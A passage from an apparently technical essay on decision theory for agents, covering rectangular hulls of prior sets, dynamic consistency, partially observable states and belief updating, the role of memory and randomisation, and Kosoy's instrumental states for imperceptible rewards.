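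An agent can make its set rectangular by adding all the missing combinations. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) calls the result the rectangular hull and shows that it restores consistency over time. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes the change as letting the agent's beliefs after different observations come from different priors.

For the agent with the coin, the larger set includes a model in which the second toss always lands tails. The ticket is then worth nothing in the worst case from the start, so the agent plans to take the 0.4 and does so. This is the same policy it ended up with before, and it still gives up 0.1 under every one of the original models. Rectangularity makes the agent's plans consistent over time, but only by adding some models that the agent had good reason to exclude. The agent could instead keep its original set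 and carry out its original plan, much as Petersen's rule makes an agent take its earlier plans into account.

Some non-rectangular sets cause no conflict. In the two-try problem, suppose the agent's probability for the 0.8 chance ranges from 0.49 to 0.6. The least favourable prior for trying the unknown action is 0.49, both at the start and after a success. The agent tries the unknown action and repeats it only if it succeeds, which gives at least 1.106 expected successes under every prior in the set. Unlike the agent with no weights, it learns from the first try, and it never wants to change its plan.

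### When the agent cannot see the state

In the toy theorem, the agent always knows which state it is in. Suppose instead that a prize is behind one of two doors, and an agent that can't see which one always opens the left door. When the prize is on the left, the agent ends with the prize when it could have ended without it, and when the prize is on the right, the reverse happens. The graph of final states then has arrows in both directions between having the prize and not having it, so by the theorem only indifference between the two explains the policy. But if the prize is equally likely to be behind either door, even an agent that badly wants it can do no better than always opening the left one.

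The proof fails because it assumes that the agent can achieve the highest utility among the reachable final states. Each state has an action that leads to the prize, so this utility is 1. But the agent does not see which state it is in, so the highest utility it can expect is ½.

We can again replace the state with a belief, here a probability for each state the agent might be in. Unknown transition probabilities are a special case, because we can treat them as a hidden part of the state that never changes. The Bellman equation then applies to beliefs, and the agent that always opens the left door satisfies it.

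An agent needs memory to keep track of its belief. Suppose an agent in the corridor starts at either end with equal probability and wants to reach the middle. It can see whether it is in the middle, but the two ends look the same. Moves carry no penalty and always succeed, except that a move into a wall has no effect. Without a memory or a clock, the agent must use the same rule at both ends on every step. Always moving right works half the time, while choosing a direction at random on each step works with probability 7/8 within three steps. An agent that remembers its last move can go right and then, if it is still at an end, left, and always succeed within two steps. Randomising never helps an agent that sees the whole state and knows the transition probabilities, but here it partly makes up for the missing memory.

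Agents can also store information in their surroundings. If an agent without memory sees where the prize is but must choose a door later, it can leave a lamp on for "left" and off for "right". The agent cares only about the prize, but to an observer who sees it turn the lamp on in one case and off in the other, it would seem to have no consistent preference about lamps. If the same agent had a memory, it would waste any effort it spent on the lamp. Memory protected an agent with preferential gaps from money pumps, but even an agent with an ordinary goal may need memory or some substitute for it.

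Memory doesn't help an agent that never observes anything relevant. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy 2019) gives an example with two actions and two hypotheses. Under one hypothesis, the first action always leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the second to a state with a reward of 0. Under the other, the rewards are swapped. The agent receives the same observation whatever happens, and it does not observe its reward. No mistake is irreversible, but the agent can never find out which hypothesis is true. With an even prior, it expects a reward of ½ on each step, while an agent that knew the true hypothesis would earn 1.

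Consistency does not rule out any policy here. Over n steps, a policy that takes the first action k times earns k under one hypothesis and n − k under the other. The two totals add up to n, so no policy dominates another, and every policy is optimal under a prior that gives the two hypotheses equal probability.

Kosoy attributes the problem to rewards that differ between states that no experiment could tell apart. She therefore defines *instrumental states* by the probabilities of what the agent would observe under every possible course of action, and lets rewards depend only on instrumental states. She proves that if such a reward is continuous, and the reward of a mixture of states is the probability-weighted average of their rewards, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of it.

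The experiment may set the agent back. In one of her examples, an agent uses levers to make paperclips inside a shuttered box, and opening the shutter to look at the paperclips ruins them. In another, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see every ball, but it does not know which metal is heavier until it has weighed some.

Kosoy also considers rewards that depend on both the instrumental state and the history of observations. An agent can estimate these only if it remembers its whole history, and if it forgets, it may never be able to estimate them again. For any policy and prior, some reward of this kind makes the policy optimal. Kosoy therefore regards rewards that depend only on the instrumental state as the better model of goal-directed behaviour.
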